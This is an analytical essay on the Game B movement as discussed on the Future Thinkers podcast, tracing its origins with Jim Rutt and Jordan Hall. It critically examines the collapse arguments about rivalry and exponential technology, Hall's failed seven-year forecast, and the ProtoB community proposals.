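# Game B on the Future Thinkers podcast: the interviews with Jordan Hall and Jim Rutt

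## What is Game B, and how did Future Thinkers come to present it?

Game B is a proposed decentralized, cooperative social order that would succeed present-day civilization. Its best-known originators, the former technology executives Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall, call the existing order Game A and believe that competition for advantage is leading it to destroy itself. A group around the two men worked on Game B in Virginia in 2012 and 2013. The idea reached a wider audience several years later, largely through podcasts and social media. The hosts of one of those podcasts, Future Thinkers, interviewed Hall in four episodes and Rutt in two between 2017 and 2020.

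Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova started the show at the end of 2013 as a conversation between the two of them. They describe themselves on Future Thinkers as entrepreneurs who have lived in several countries, spent more than fifteen years on "personal transformation", and want to help people adapt to a changing world. The podcast has since grown into a wider business with courses, an online community and a village project. Neither host claims to be a researcher, and they mostly interview people whose ideas they already like.

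Hall, who went by Jordan Greenhall when the show first interviewed him, founded the video-software company DivX in 2000. He later co-founded Neurohacker Collective, which sells Qualia, a supplement meant to improve mental performance. He was also a trustee of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity science, the study of how elaborate systems arise from simple parts. Rutt became chief executive of the domain-name company Network Solutions in 1999 and, according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*, negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign. He also chaired the Santa Fe Institute, from 2009 to 2012 according to Life Itself's *Jim Rutt*. He died on 27 May 2026. In the obituary note *howdy on the other side*, Rowson (2026), a four-time guest on Rutt's podcast, called him a major architect of Game B but added that the idea was by no means entirely his.

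### From a political party to a civilization

Most of what is known about Game B's beginnings comes from Rutt's memory. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a podcast interview recorded years after the events, he recalled deciding around 1994, while he was chief technology officer of a multinational publisher, that the system he worked in was "fundamentally rotten", though he had no remedy for it. In about 2008, after a trustee meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, he and Hall talked for three or four hours and found that they largely agreed. They kept talking on and off for the next few years, and in 2012 Rutt wrote down his ideas in a 64-page paper that the movement calls the Rutt Doc. He sent it to Hall first.

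Other readers responded, an online group formed, and in September 2012 eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia, to decide what to do. They chose to found a political party. The Emancipation Party went public late that year with a website, a membership scheme and 25 or 30 core members. Its platform included a "citizenship wage" (in effect a universal basic income), a new monetary system and an end to the drug war. When Rutt spoke to Denizen, he still admired these proposals but had come to think the plan behind them naive, because it assumed that adding ten reforms to the existing nation-state and economy would be enough.

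Game B began as a way to recruit people to the group's political party. Hall drew the party on a 24-foot whiteboard, with a ramp leading up to it that represented a looser activity to bring people in. Over the following months, most of the group concluded that this activity mattered more than the party. They thought institutions were adapting too slowly to new technology and ecological limits, and that no elected party could fix this by passing laws. Interest in the party faded, and the group's aim became what Rutt calls a civilization-level social operating system.

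The group did not last long enough to build one. It tried to raise philanthropic money and to adapt Reddit's source code for its own discussions, but it split into factions. One division was between members who wanted to redesign institutions and members who thought people had to work on themselves first. Rutt told Denizen he found it ironic that perhaps a hundred people at most, all hoping to design a more cooperative civilization, could not get along. They had never discussed how to govern themselves. He proposed that they go into "spore mode," in which each member would carry the ideas away, like a spore from a fern, in case conditions were better later.

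Accounts differ slightly on the dates. Rebel Wisdom, a film and podcast channel that interviewed original members in 2019, says the project began in 2013 and stalled after a year. In November 2019, Hall also placed the meetings about six years earlier. Rutt gives a more detailed chronology, and the other accounts roughly fit it if the party dates from the autumn of 2012 and the turn to Game B came in the following months.

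The sources are less clear about who coined the name. Rutt remembered Hall giving the ramp some name as he drew it, but he did not repeat what Hall called it, and according to Rebel Wisdom's history the name came only "in time". Hall is a reasonable guess, but neither source confirms it. The origin of "deep code", another of the group's terms, is better documented, because Hall told Gilliland and Ivanova that Rutt had coined it.

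### What the two names mean

Hall explained the word "game" in the first of two Future Thinkers episodes on deep code. He argued that people have perhaps twenty or thirty basic needs, from food and shelter to a sense of connection with something larger, and that they invent institutions, such as grocery stores and potluck dinners, to meet them. Each institution has roles for people to play and some way of telling whether it is going well, and it lasts only as long as people keep taking part. A civilization is the whole collection of such institutions. Calling it a game means that people made it and could make a different one.

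Game A, then, is the collection that people now live in, seen as a set of institutions driven by competition for advantage. Gilliland and Ivanova offered the fullest short definition of its successor in 2020, in the show notes to their second interview with Rutt. There, on Future Thinkers, they equated Game A with the Western status quo and listed the principles of Game B:

- It is self-organizing, so that order comes from the participants and nobody imposes it from the top.
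- It is network-oriented, where Game A is individualist.
- It is decentralized.
- It is "meta-stable", which the hosts gloss as evolving without being volatile.
- It serves the flourishing of human beings and of other living things.

They added that at least hundreds of millions of people must be able to live in Game B, which rules out an elite refuge or scattered communes.

These principles give little idea of what living in Game B would be like. The first four describe a form of organization that the internet has to a fair degree, yet Hall regards the social media that run on it as almost completely toxic. The fifth is an aim that defenders of many other systems, including the present one, would share. The list doesn't cover who would own land, who would make and enforce laws, or what would happen to people who refused to cooperate.

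The founders mostly treat this vagueness as a virtue. Denizen's host read them a description from the Game B wiki, which volunteers wrote without either man's involvement. Rutt liked that it was amorphous, because he thought people were still exploring what Game B might be. Hall was warier of definitions in general. He thought they mislead anyone who wants to be done thinking, and he compared the wiki's points to stars that a sailor steers by. Hall himself offers several formulas and asks the listener to notice what they have in common. On The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, he called Game B a "meta-protocol for hyper-collaboration", meaning roughly a shared way for strangers to find one another and work together without a central plan.

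In the same conversation he proposed that everyone is already playing Game B, most of them at "level zero". That is hard to reconcile with the statement in the 2020 show notes that Game B does not yet exist. The name seems to refer both to a future society that would replace the present one and to a skill at cooperating, which people have to different degrees and can improve. Hardly anyone would deny that the skill exists, but its existence is no evidence that the society is possible. A listener who accepts the second idea can easily feel that it supports the first. Sympathizers also found Game B unclear. One commenter under Rowson's note remembered people at a roast of Rutt asking what Game B even was, and added that early in 2026 he had been working on a series of essays meant to clarify it.

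### The interviews

Future Thinkers came to Game B through brain supplements. Its early guests included Daniel Schmachtenberger, who co-founded Neurohacker Collective with Hall. He talked about techniques for improving brain function and later about threats to human survival. He had appeared in four episodes by the time the hosts introduced Hall with the remark that if they seemed to love the people at Neurohacker, "that's because we do". The same page recommended Qualia, Neurohacker's supplement, and offered listeners ten per cent off. The hosts were promoting a guest's product while they interviewed him, which doesn't discredit what Hall said, but these episodes are not cross-examinations.

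| Episodes | Guest | Subject | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 047, 048 | Hall | Global collapse, collective intelligence, sovereignty | About August 2017 |
| 057–059 | Schmachtenberger | The causes of existential risk | Between August 2017 and June 2019 |
| 062, 063 | Hall | Deep code and how people learn | Between August 2017 and June 2019 |
| 105 | Rutt | Game B and its origins | September 2019 |
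| 133 | Rutt | Game B in practice | 8 December 2020 |

The dates of the two Rutt episodes come from the show's feed (Future Thinkers, 2019; Future Thinkers, 2020). The first date is inferred from the interview, in which Hall quoted a line from the latest episode of *Game of Thrones*, which HBO broadcast in August 2017. The middle rows can be dated only by their episode numbers, given that episode 097 appeared on 5 June 2019. Hall seems to have made no further appearances, since the hosts listed the same four interviews with him alongside a later episode of their own.

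The podcast introduced the vocabulary in stages. In 2017 Hall's main terms were sensemaking, or turning perceptions into an understanding good enough to act on, and sovereignty, by which he meant a person's or group's capacity to perceive, make sense of and act on their situation. He argued that sovereign individuals could combine into a collective intelligence, a group able to understand and solve what no member could alone. The transcript of episode 047 does not contain the name Game B. The second half of the conversation, which the show summarized as being about sovereignty and "the importance of feminine power", does not appear to use the name either, at least in the long passage that another website reprinted.

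Schmachtenberger's three episodes added the distinction between rivalrous and anti-rivalrous arrangements. An arrangement is rivalrous if one party gains at the expense of another or of what they share, and anti-rivalrous if one party's gain also benefits the others. He connected this distinction to exponential technology, which helps to make better technology, so that its power grows at an accelerating rate. Then, in the deep code episodes, Hall introduced the idea of civilization as a game. He said a new civilization would have to handle the problems of the 21st century, coexist with the old one and manage the transition between them. Hall was describing Game B without using the name, which he had known for about five years.

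The name became prominent on Future Thinkers in September 2019, when the hosts asked Rutt what Game A and Game B were. Rutt also called Game B "the fifth attractor". In complexity science, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, and Rowson lists the four that Rutt feared as neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse. By December 2020, the discussion had moved on to ProtoBs, small experimental communities meant to try out Game B principles inside the existing society. The hosts now describe their whole podcast as being about evolution "towards a Game B society", a label that listeners in 2017 would not have recognized.

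### How far the show carried the idea

The show's influence cannot be measured without listening figures. Gilliland and Ivanova put Schmachtenberger and Hall first and second on their list of top episodes, ahead of the far more famous psychologist Jordan Peterson, but they give no numbers, and the order may only reflect their own taste.

A few websites passed on material from the interviews. In *Jordan Hall Explains Why Humanity Might be on the Verge of Global Collapse*, Jordan Bates reprinted about 3,000 words of the 2017 conversation on the website HighExistence and urged readers to listen to the rest. But Bates was a friend of the hosts and had recently interviewed Schmachtenberger, so the interview seems to have spread among acquaintances. The P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer cooperation, gave the Schmachtenberger episodes a page on its wiki, *Daniel Schmachtenberger on Solving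 The Generator Functions of Existential Risks*. A blog post, Globehackers' *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, repeated the show's list of topics for the same interview. All three spread the diagnosis of collapse but did little to spread the name Game B.

The clearest effect was on the hosts. They based a June 2019 episode, *Sovereignty vs. Identity*, on Hall's account of sovereignty, drawing on weekly calls with people taking their personal evolution course. They also cited two of Hall's essays in a separate episode on collective intelligence.

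The name spread mainly in 2019, through several outlets including Future Thinkers. Rutt began his own podcast that June and released *EP8 Jordan “Greenhall” Hall and Game B* in August. He appeared on Future Thinkers a month later, and the notes to that episode referred listeners to his interview with Hall. Rebel Wisdom, which was already interviewing original members for a film, opened its *Collective Intelligence Series* with Hall and Schmachtenberger in early September. The P2P Foundation took its entry on Game B, *Jordan Hall on the Emergence of the Game B of Universal Cooperation*, from Rutt's podcast. In *Finding Sovereignty in a Mad World*, however, the podcaster Eamon Armstrong traced his interest in Hall to essays he had read in 2017.

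Future Thinkers can fairly claim an early start, since it covered Hall's ideas at length about two years before Rutt had his own podcast. In November 2019 Hall called the growth of Game B groups on Twitter and elsewhere "totally spontaneous", without singling out any channel, and said he had spoken directly with practically none of the people involved. This was a convenient belief for him, because he thought Game B should grow without leaders. He was speaking on the podcast of Rutt, Game B's other founder, in his second appearance there in four months.

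## Why did the guests think present civilization would destroy itself?

Hall and Rutt wanted to replace Game A because they expected the way it works to make it collapse, even without an outside cause such as an asteroid or a volcano. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, Rutt introduced Hall as "pretty well-known for saying the end is near". He then listed some ways the end might come, including ecological ruin, a financial crash with a civil war, one or two epidemics, and perhaps mass insanity brought on by the internet.

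Rutt's complaint in the 1990s had been milder. He told Denizen that the system did not give most people a good life, and he pointed to the growing wealth gap, weakening social ties and a high crime rate, though he added that crime had since fallen. By 2019 he was worrying about physical limits. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, an interview with Schmachtenberger, he noted that humans and their domesticated animals make up most of the biomass of large mammals, and domesticated birds about 70 per cent of bird biomass. Those figures are sound. He also thought that growth was still exponential, but world population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s, rather than the 11 billion Rutt had in mind.

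### Hall's diagnosis

In the first 2017 episode, Gilliland asked what the biggest problems of the next five to ten years would be, and Hall named three. The first was that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, so people can no longer ignore what they do to the soil, the oceans and the atmosphere. The second was that people are bad at managing conflict, which he thought they could get away with until the 1940s, presumably because nobody had nuclear weapons before then. The third was that people have given power to tools that manipulate their users, such as Facebook and phones that exploit dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Hall said that a civilization that cannot handle all three problems at once will collapse.

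Hall thought these problems made one another worse. People whose tools leave them agitated make bad decisions, as they do after driving all night, while the decisions get harder. He blamed newspapers as well as social media. He put the chance that a *New York Times* article would leave him worse off at 99 per cent, and recommended books from the nineteenth century. As evidence that reality was getting harder to deal with, he cited a fragile financial system, falling crop yields, and Syria, where he thought climate change had helped break a weak state whose refugees then strained France and Italy. World cereal yields have in fact kept rising, though climate change keeps them lower than they would otherwise be, and researchers dispute how much drought contributed to the Syrian war.

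Hall's main example of bad decision-making was the United States government. He said that leaders who see civil unrest coming will try an old remedy, picking a fight with a foreign enemy big enough to unite the country. He thought North Korea was too small. He claimed to know that people were already discussing such a plan, but didn't say who. The example is meant to show leaders acting on an obsolete model of the world, but Hall only asserted that the remedy no longer works and never explained why.

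The example rests on Hall's theory that people usually cope with the world through what he calls the paradigmatic mind. A child builds a model of reality, including identities, relationships and rules of thumb, and then relies on it as an adult. Someone who has learned how to farm and how to treat the neighbours can use that knowledge for decades. Perhaps two or three times a century, a large part of the shared model stops working, and society goes through a crisis before settling on a revised one.

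This works while the crises are far enough apart for people to finish rebuilding. Hall thinks the world now changes faster than people can revise their models, so the next breakdown arrives before they have recovered from the last. They stop trusting any model and can no longer make sense of their surroundings. He proposed sovereignty and collective intelligence as remedies because he thinks no individual can keep an adequate model of such a world.

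Institutions often lag behind technology, and many people will recognize the confusion Hall describes. But he gave no measure of how fast the world changes or how fast people can revise their models, so there is no way to tell whether the world now changes too fast for them to keep up. A German born in 1890 could have lived through an empire, a republic, hyperinflation, a dictatorship, two lost world wars and the partition of the country. That is far more than Hall's two or three breakdowns a century, yet West Germany was a stable society by 1960. Hall could fairly answer that tens of millions of people died in those upheavals, and that nobody should want to go through them again with modern weapons.

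When he returned for the deep code episodes, Hall made the claim more general. He told Future Thinkers that a candle works by consuming its fuel, so it must eventually go out. He thinks present civilization is designed the same way, though nobody can say how long it has left. He also thinks delay makes the collapse worse, because people cling to failing methods that bring a burst of apparent success while using up what they will need later.

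Unlike a candle, which can't find more wax, civilizations have changed fuels several times. Schmachtenberger's reply, on Rutt's podcast, was that when people become more efficient, they find new uses for the energy they save and may end up using more than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. The effect is real, but its size varies and it doesn't always cancel out the savings. Britain uses less energy than it did in 2000 and has a larger economy, although this is partly because it imports more of its manufactured goods. Hall's claim about delay has a similar weakness. It assumes that a civilization that delays its collapse mostly becomes more fragile, but it may also develop useful technologies such as vaccines and solar panels.

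### The rivalry argument

The candle is only an image. Schmachtenberger gave the fullest account on the show of what consumes the wax, in episodes 057 to 059 of Future Thinkers. A one-line version appears in Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct*: "Rivalrous dynamics multiplied by exponential tech self terminate." Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Competitors who try to win at one another's expense harm the loser, and often harm things that everyone shares, such as air, forests or reliable information.
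2. Exponential technology keeps multiplying the harm that each competitor can do.
3. Nobody can stop the growth, since whoever holds back loses to whoever does not.
4. The world that absorbs the harm is finite.
5. If rivalry continues, the harm will therefore exceed what the world can absorb.
6. So either people end rivalry or humanity comes to an end.

Schmachtenberger had already illustrated the third premise on Future Thinkers with a story about early tribes. They live in peace until one discovers that it can kill its neighbours and take their riverfront. The others then have to arm or lose by default. Small tribes band together against a large one, the large one finds allies of its own, and over time these alliances grow into kingdoms, nation states and trading blocs. Eventually, a war between the biggest alliances would destroy whatever they were fighting over, turning a win-lose contest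 into a lose-lose one.

The same thing can happen without a war. In Schmachtenberger's forest example, every tribe would like the forest to survive, but each expects the others to cut it down, so each cuts as fast as it can. He calls this a multipolar trap, where each party's best short-term choice leads to the worst result for all. He thinks arms races have the same structure. Hardly anyone wants a world of AI-controlled weaponized drones, he said, but each government expects the others to sign a treaty and then break it in secret. The overview *Metacrisis* lists such traps and perverse economic incentives among the "generator functions" (shared root causes) that he sees behind ecological destruction, nuclear war and threats from AI.

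Schmachtenberger told Rutt that competition in nature hasn't ended the same way because predators and prey improve together. If lions get a little faster, they catch the slower gazelles, and the faster gazelles breed. The most dangerous lion is perhaps twice as dangerous as an ordinary one. Technology breaks this balance. People can start fishing with mile-long nets while the fish stay the same, and a president may command billions of times the killing power of an ordinary citizen.

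He overstates some of his evidence. He told Gilliland and Ivanova that the world had hundreds of times the nuclear capacity needed to kill all life on Earth, which no serious estimate supports. He also counted Byzantium among the civilizations that brought about their own end, although the Ottomans were a major cause of its fall. His argument can still hold despite both mistakes, because it rests mainly on its logic.

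But the argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. The harm that competitors do depends on how much power they have and what fraction of it they use destructively. If their power doubles every decade while that fraction halves, the harm stays level. States have had nuclear weapons since 1945, for example, but none has used one in war since August of that year. Exponential power leads to exponential harm only if people cannot limit their rivalry, and the numbered premises don't establish that.

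### Can people keep rivalry within bounds?

A simple game shows why this matters. Two countries each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. The scores are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | Scores without a penalty | Scores with a penalty of 3 for racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
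| Both race | 1 each | −2 each |

Without a penalty, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Schmachtenberger's forest is another example of it. With a penalty of 3 for racing, a country does better by holding back, even though the two are still rivals and no wiser than before. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if the other races.

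The two countries may not need an outside enforcer if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and after that always races. A country that races first gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of each further round is above one half. It would not be if a single successful race could settle the contest for good. Schmachtenberger worried most about this case, in which the side that gets the weapon first wins the war.

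Secrecy also weakens deterrence. If the enforcer catches only half of those who race, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, a lone racer can expect 3.5, and racing is again the better choice. To restore restraint, the enforcer would have to catch more than two in three racers or punish them more severely.

Rutt put a political version of this objection to Schmachtenberger in the 2019 interview. He said he was playing "the cheerful skeptic" and did not commit himself to the position. He asked why not repair liberal democracy by getting money out of politics and making polluters pay for the damage they do. He suggested a carbon tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, and a 200 per cent tax on advertising. If China refused to tax carbon, importing countries could add a tariff to its goods. Rutt also mentioned Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared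 resources, and observed that competitive economies surrounded the communities she studied.

Schmachtenberger called this programme "formally impossible", mainly because the enforcers are competing too. Politicians need money and allies to get elected, companies that would lose from a law pay to have it changed, and a multinational can move its headquarters to a friendlier country. Countries face the same trap with each other. If the United States put a tariff on Chinese goods, Brazil or Russia could keep buying them, and American voters would soon ask why they were falling behind. No one can force a state with nuclear weapons to give them up. He also argued that new technology will give small groups, and even individuals, the power to cause a catastrophe. The police would have little power over someone who had set an engineered pandemic to be released if he was killed.

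Rutt disputed some of this, then accepted for the sake of argument that there was no way out within the present game so that the conversation could move on. He probably should have held out longer. Schmachtenberger had given good reasons to expect enforcement to be partial, expensive and liable to decay, but they fell far short of proving it impossible. The European Union has since adopted something close to Rutt's tariff, a carbon charge that applies from 2026 to imports of steel, cement and some other goods.

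The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and richer members help poorer ones pay for alternatives. Every member of the United Nations joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Some members secretly cheated, as Schmachtenberger predicts. Emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, then fell after scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. But the problem was fairly easy to solve, because a small number of companies made the chemicals and affordable substitutes soon appeared.

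Arms control has a much patchier record. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and the superpowers made most of those cuts while they were still rivals or shortly afterwards. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. That treaty had no inspectors, so the case fits both Schmachtenberger's account of secret defection and the game, in which a penalty is useless if nobody catches the cheats.

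Ostrom's work bears most directly on the story of the forest. She described Swiss villages and Spanish irrigation communities that had shared pastures and water for centuries without ruining them. The users watched one another and punished first offences lightly and later ones more heavily. She also recorded failures, including Turkish fisheries whose users could not agree on rules. Schmachtenberger might accept all of this, since he said on Future Thinkers that tribes could cooperate because they stayed small enough for everyone to know whom they were hurting. The disagreement is about whether anything similar can work among eight billion strangers, which can't be settled with Ostrom's evidence from villages.

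These cases show that rivalry sometimes stays within bounds, but the guests could make a stronger version of their argument. If one failure could be fatal, restraint that usually works isn't enough. A civilization with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. To survive for long, people have to keep reducing the annual risk, and dangerous technology in the hands of small groups would raise it.

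This worry is serious, but it gives no special support to the sixth step, in which people must end rivalry altogether. By Schmachtenberger's account, the peaceful tribes lost to the first tribe that armed itself. A society that gave up rivalry would face the same danger from its first defector, and would need a way to restrain people who did not want to cooperate. If no enforcer can do that reliably, Game B is as vulnerable as Game A.

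### The seven-year forecast

Hall added a timeline to the rivalry argument in the second half of his 2017 conversation, which Future Thinkers called *Sovereignty in Chaos*. He told the hosts that everyone would probably die, because humanity was unlikely to have what it takes to get through. In the passage that Bates reprinted, he said he would not be at all surprised to see a great many people dying within a year, and that he would be "shocked out of my mind" if it didn't happen within seven. He meant something "vastly worse" than World War II, and he thought every variable pointed that way.

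The *Game of Thrones* episode that dates the recording first aired on HBO on 13 August 2017, and the next episode aired a week later, so Hall's seven years ended in August 2024.

Most estimates of the deaths in World War II fall between 60 and 85 million, in a world of about 2.3 billion people. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021, and the higher estimates for the whole pandemic reach about 30 million. The wars of those seven years, including the ones in Ethiopia, Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, probably killed no more than a few million people, even counting hunger and disease. Together, the highest figures come to roughly half the lowest estimate for World War II, in a world with more than three times as many people. That is about 0.4 per cent of the population, compared with about 3 per cent in World War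 II.

The forecast failed by a wide margin. The pandemic was the kind of event that Hall and his friends had in mind, and the scramble for masks and vaccines showed countries putting themselves first. But competing companies also produced several effective vaccines within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that civilization has lost the ability to respond to reality.

The rivalry argument gives no date, so none of this refutes it, and no number of quiet decades would count against it. But the record does cast doubt on Hall's ability to read the trends. In the deep code episodes he said that his framework could be used to predict what might happen over the next 5 to 30 years, and the seven-year forecast is the clearest test of that claim. "Shocked out of my mind" suggests that he was at least 95 per cent confident. A sceptic who in 2017 put the chance of such a catastrophe at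 5 per cent would have given the actual outcome, no catastrophe, at least nineteen times the probability that Hall did.

One failed forecast is not much of a track record, and the world may have been lucky. A one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe worse than World War II over seven years would have been an appalling risk, yet nine times out of ten it would not have happened.

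## What did Hall and Rutt propose instead, and has it been tried?

In the interview with Denizen, Hall said that foraging bands cooperated well but stayed small, and that Game A absorbed them because its hierarchies could organize many more people. He said Game B would have to work at Game A's size without destroying itself or being as easy to absorb as the bands were.

In their interviews with Gilliland and Ivanova, Hall talked about what people would have to learn, and Rutt talked about the communities they would live in. The original group had split over which should come first, but both men later decided that each depends on the other. Rutt told Denizen that more capable people can run better institutions, and that better institutions, such as schools, produce more capable people.

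### What people would have to learn

Hall's basic term was sovereignty. In his examples on Future Thinkers, a person can perceive a situation and make sense of it without being able to act. Someone may see that the oceans are getting warmer and more acidic, understand that this will kill coral reefs, and still have no power to prevent it. Acting can also interfere with perceiving. A child who reaches for something at the bottom of a clear pond stirs up ripples and can no longer see it.

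Sovereignty differs from skill because it depends on the situation. In the deep code episodes, Hall gave the example of a good juggler who gets on a unicycle and can no longer cope, despite knowing as much about juggling as before. Strong emotion can have a similar effect, so he advised people upset by a news story to calm down before deciding what to make of it.

In Hall's scheme, sovereign people can form a temporary collective intelligence to solve a problem. They gather, work out how each of them sees it, produce a solution and then leave to join other groups. He thought good bands, sports teams and Navy SEAL units already work this way, but conceded that they may need years of practice and that a whole society would have to do it much faster. The members' sovereignty limits what the group can do. When talking to Gilliland and Ivanova, who are a couple, Hall expected to miss signals they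 had learned to read in each other. If one of the three became upset, the others would have to help that person recover or wait until it passed.

Some research supports Hall here. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported tests of 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. Members of the better groups read other people's feelings accurately and took turns talking, and this mattered more than the members' average intelligence. Later researchers have questioned how strong the effect is, and results from such small groups may not apply to a civilization.

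When Gilliland asked for groups that were already succeeding, Hall named the Santa Fe Institute. An economist and a physicist there may put aside the assumptions of their fields and look together at a problem that neither could see from within their own field. Hall thought the scientists were a lot better at this than most people, but still not very good.

His other example was a project by his eldest daughter. When she was in sixth grade, they agreed that she would spend three months making something in Minecraft, a block-building video game, with seven people contributing. She recruited them within 48 hours. They played for most of the three months, and with a couple of weeks left Hall could see no result and no plan. She then called the others together, and they built something he found "absolutely astounding" in four or five days, working about four hours a day. One child did the programming,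 another laid out the space and another worked on a story, apparently without anyone in charge. Hall doubted that a team of senior designers could have matched it in the time. He concluded that children born since about 2000 do by instinct what the Santa Fe scientists do with effort.

This story is one father's account of one group of friends. The children chose to take part, nobody's living depended on the result, and anyone who got bored could stop. Hall had set the requirements and the deadline, and his daughter called the meeting, so the group wasn't entirely leaderless. To show that the method scales, someone would have to find strangers with conflicting interests who repeatedly cooperate like this, and compare them with ordinary well-run teams. Hall offered no such case. The oldest members of the generation Hall considered gifted are now in their mid-twenties, and nobody has shown that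 they govern themselves better than their parents did.

For everyone else, Hall had a cycle of six steps, which he presented to Future Thinkers as the basis of all learning:

1. Discernment is sensing whether an attempt is getting closer to the goal, as when a child tries to raise one eyebrow and moves the whole face.
2. Attunement is using that sense to adjust, like turning a radio dial towards a station.
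3. Coherence comes when the separate movements start to work as one.
4. Clarity follows from coherence. The learner can now pick up the signal with little noise, as a radio does once it is on the right frequency.
5. Insight is taking in what the signal carries.
6. Embodiment turns the result into a habit, which the learner can use in the next cycle.

Once a baby has learned to tell a pea from the plate and to close its fingers, it can start learning to pick up the pea. Hall claimed that anyone who masters the cycle is ready for any circumstances, even being alone on Mars.

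Psychologists have been looking for this kind of general ability for more than a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that practising one task did surprisingly little to improve performance on similar ones. Later studies of chess, music and brain-training games have mostly found that people improve at what they practise and at very similar tasks, but little at others. The example of the juggler on the unicycle fits these findings better than it fits Hall's claim.

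Late in episode 063, Ivanova objected that all this seemed to require a lot of skill to begin with, and asked for a simpler framework or a book that a beginner could use. Hall answered that "by definition" there couldn't be one. People start from different places, he said, and recommending a book that didn't suit someone would do harm by overriding that person's judgment. He then made several simple suggestions. He said people should eat better, stop taking drugs, and get out of bad relationships if they easily can. They could also pluck one guitar string and listen until the sound dies away. He thought three to five good friends would be enough to start with.

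Ivanova made the stronger argument in this exchange. Hall's favourite example of a skill that people must find for themselves is juggling, yet *Juggling for the Complete Klutz*, a book that teaches it, has sold more than two million copies. A book can tell beginners what to try and how to notice when they are going wrong, though they still have to practise. Without a similar guide to Hall's method, nobody can tell whether a disappointed learner has misunderstood the method or the method doesn't work.

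### The fifth attractor

Rutt came to the problem from complexity science. A system in an attractor behaves like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble rolls back after a small disturbance, but a hard enough knock can send it over the rim into another bowl. *In Search of the 5th Attractor* (Rutt, 2017), the written version of a 2014 talk, illustrates such sudden changes with a star that shines steadily for billions of years and then explodes.

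The four states Rutt feared were bowls of this kind. They ranged from neofeudalism, in which everyone depends on a few owners, to collapse. Game B was to be a fifth bowl, which people would have to prepare before the marble went over the rim.

The image makes the argument look more scientific than it is. Physicists can find a system's attractors by studying its equations, but nobody has equations of that kind for a society. Rutt feared four of his five attractors and hoped for the fifth. His list leaves out a repaired version of the present system, which is what most reformers want. Rutt also told Denizen that complexity science had taught him how little anyone can predict about complex systems, and that limit should also apply to predicting the number of possible futures.

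According to the hosts' notes on Future Thinkers, his first interview also covered more practical subjects, including strong and weak ties between people. In sociology, strong ties join relatives and close friends, who help in a crisis, while weak ties join acquaintances, who pass on news and job openings from outside one's circle. People in a modern city have plenty of acquaintances but often few neighbours who would help. Rutt later planned to put people in small communities and connect those communities, which is a sensible way to provide both kinds of tie.

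Another subject was how to keep water and electricity running when larger systems fail. A power failure can also disrupt the water supply, because pumps and treatment plants need electricity. In February 2021 a winter storm caused long power cuts in Texas, and about half the state's people had trouble with their water. A town with its own well and some solar panels would probably have fared better. But a town could install these without joining Game B, and many farms and hospitals already have backup systems.

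### ProtoBs and liquid democracy

By the time of his second interview, in December 2020, Rutt had published an essay of practical steps called *A Journey to GameB*. It proposed that people start ProtoBs of about 150 members, or perhaps up to ten times that. He had no formula for running one. He told Denizen that some ProtoBs might share wealth equally, others partly or not at all, and people would see what worked. Unlike most ecovillages, ProtoBs would plan from the start to connect with one another. They would trade, perhaps in their own currency, make it easy for members to move between them, and share what they learned. The arrangements that worked would spread, and the early days of real Game B would begin only after that.

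Hall's proposal depends heavily on the figure of 150. He argued that people can gain by cheating strangers, but not by cheating within a group of that size, because they expect to keep dealing with one another. The same reasoning applies to the repeated game between two countries. But 150 is a very uncertain estimate. In 2021, researchers in Stockholm redid Dunbar's calculation from primate brains, and one of their methods gave a range from 4 to 520. Strangers also trade safely every day with the help of courts, contracts and customer reviews.

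Rutt's experience suggests that the difficulty starts well below 150. He called coherence "near the essence of Game B-ness", and used the word to mean a group's ability to work together through shared knowledge, trust and good faith. He had often achieved it with one other person, but found it harder in a group of three and harder still in a group of four. He said "forget about it" of a video call with 25 people.

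In their notes to the 2020 episode of Future Thinkers, Gilliland and Ivanova put families with small children at the core of any future society. Hall explained on Denizen that childless twenty-year-olds risk little by moving into a commune, but parents who bring their children will watch closely and won't put up with much nonsense. Gilliland and Ivanova also list the ways ProtoBs can fail and explain why failure "needs to be built into the system". Hall wanted people to "fail interestingly". If many communities try different things, most will presumably go wrong, and the others can learn from them.

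These two ideas are in tension. When a ProtoB fails, small children who never agreed to the experiment will be among those who lose their home, school and friends. Although ordinary life is hard on many children too, as Rutt could fairly say, founders who recruit families and expect most communities to fail owe them a way out, including a right to take their money with them and schooling that other schools will recognize.

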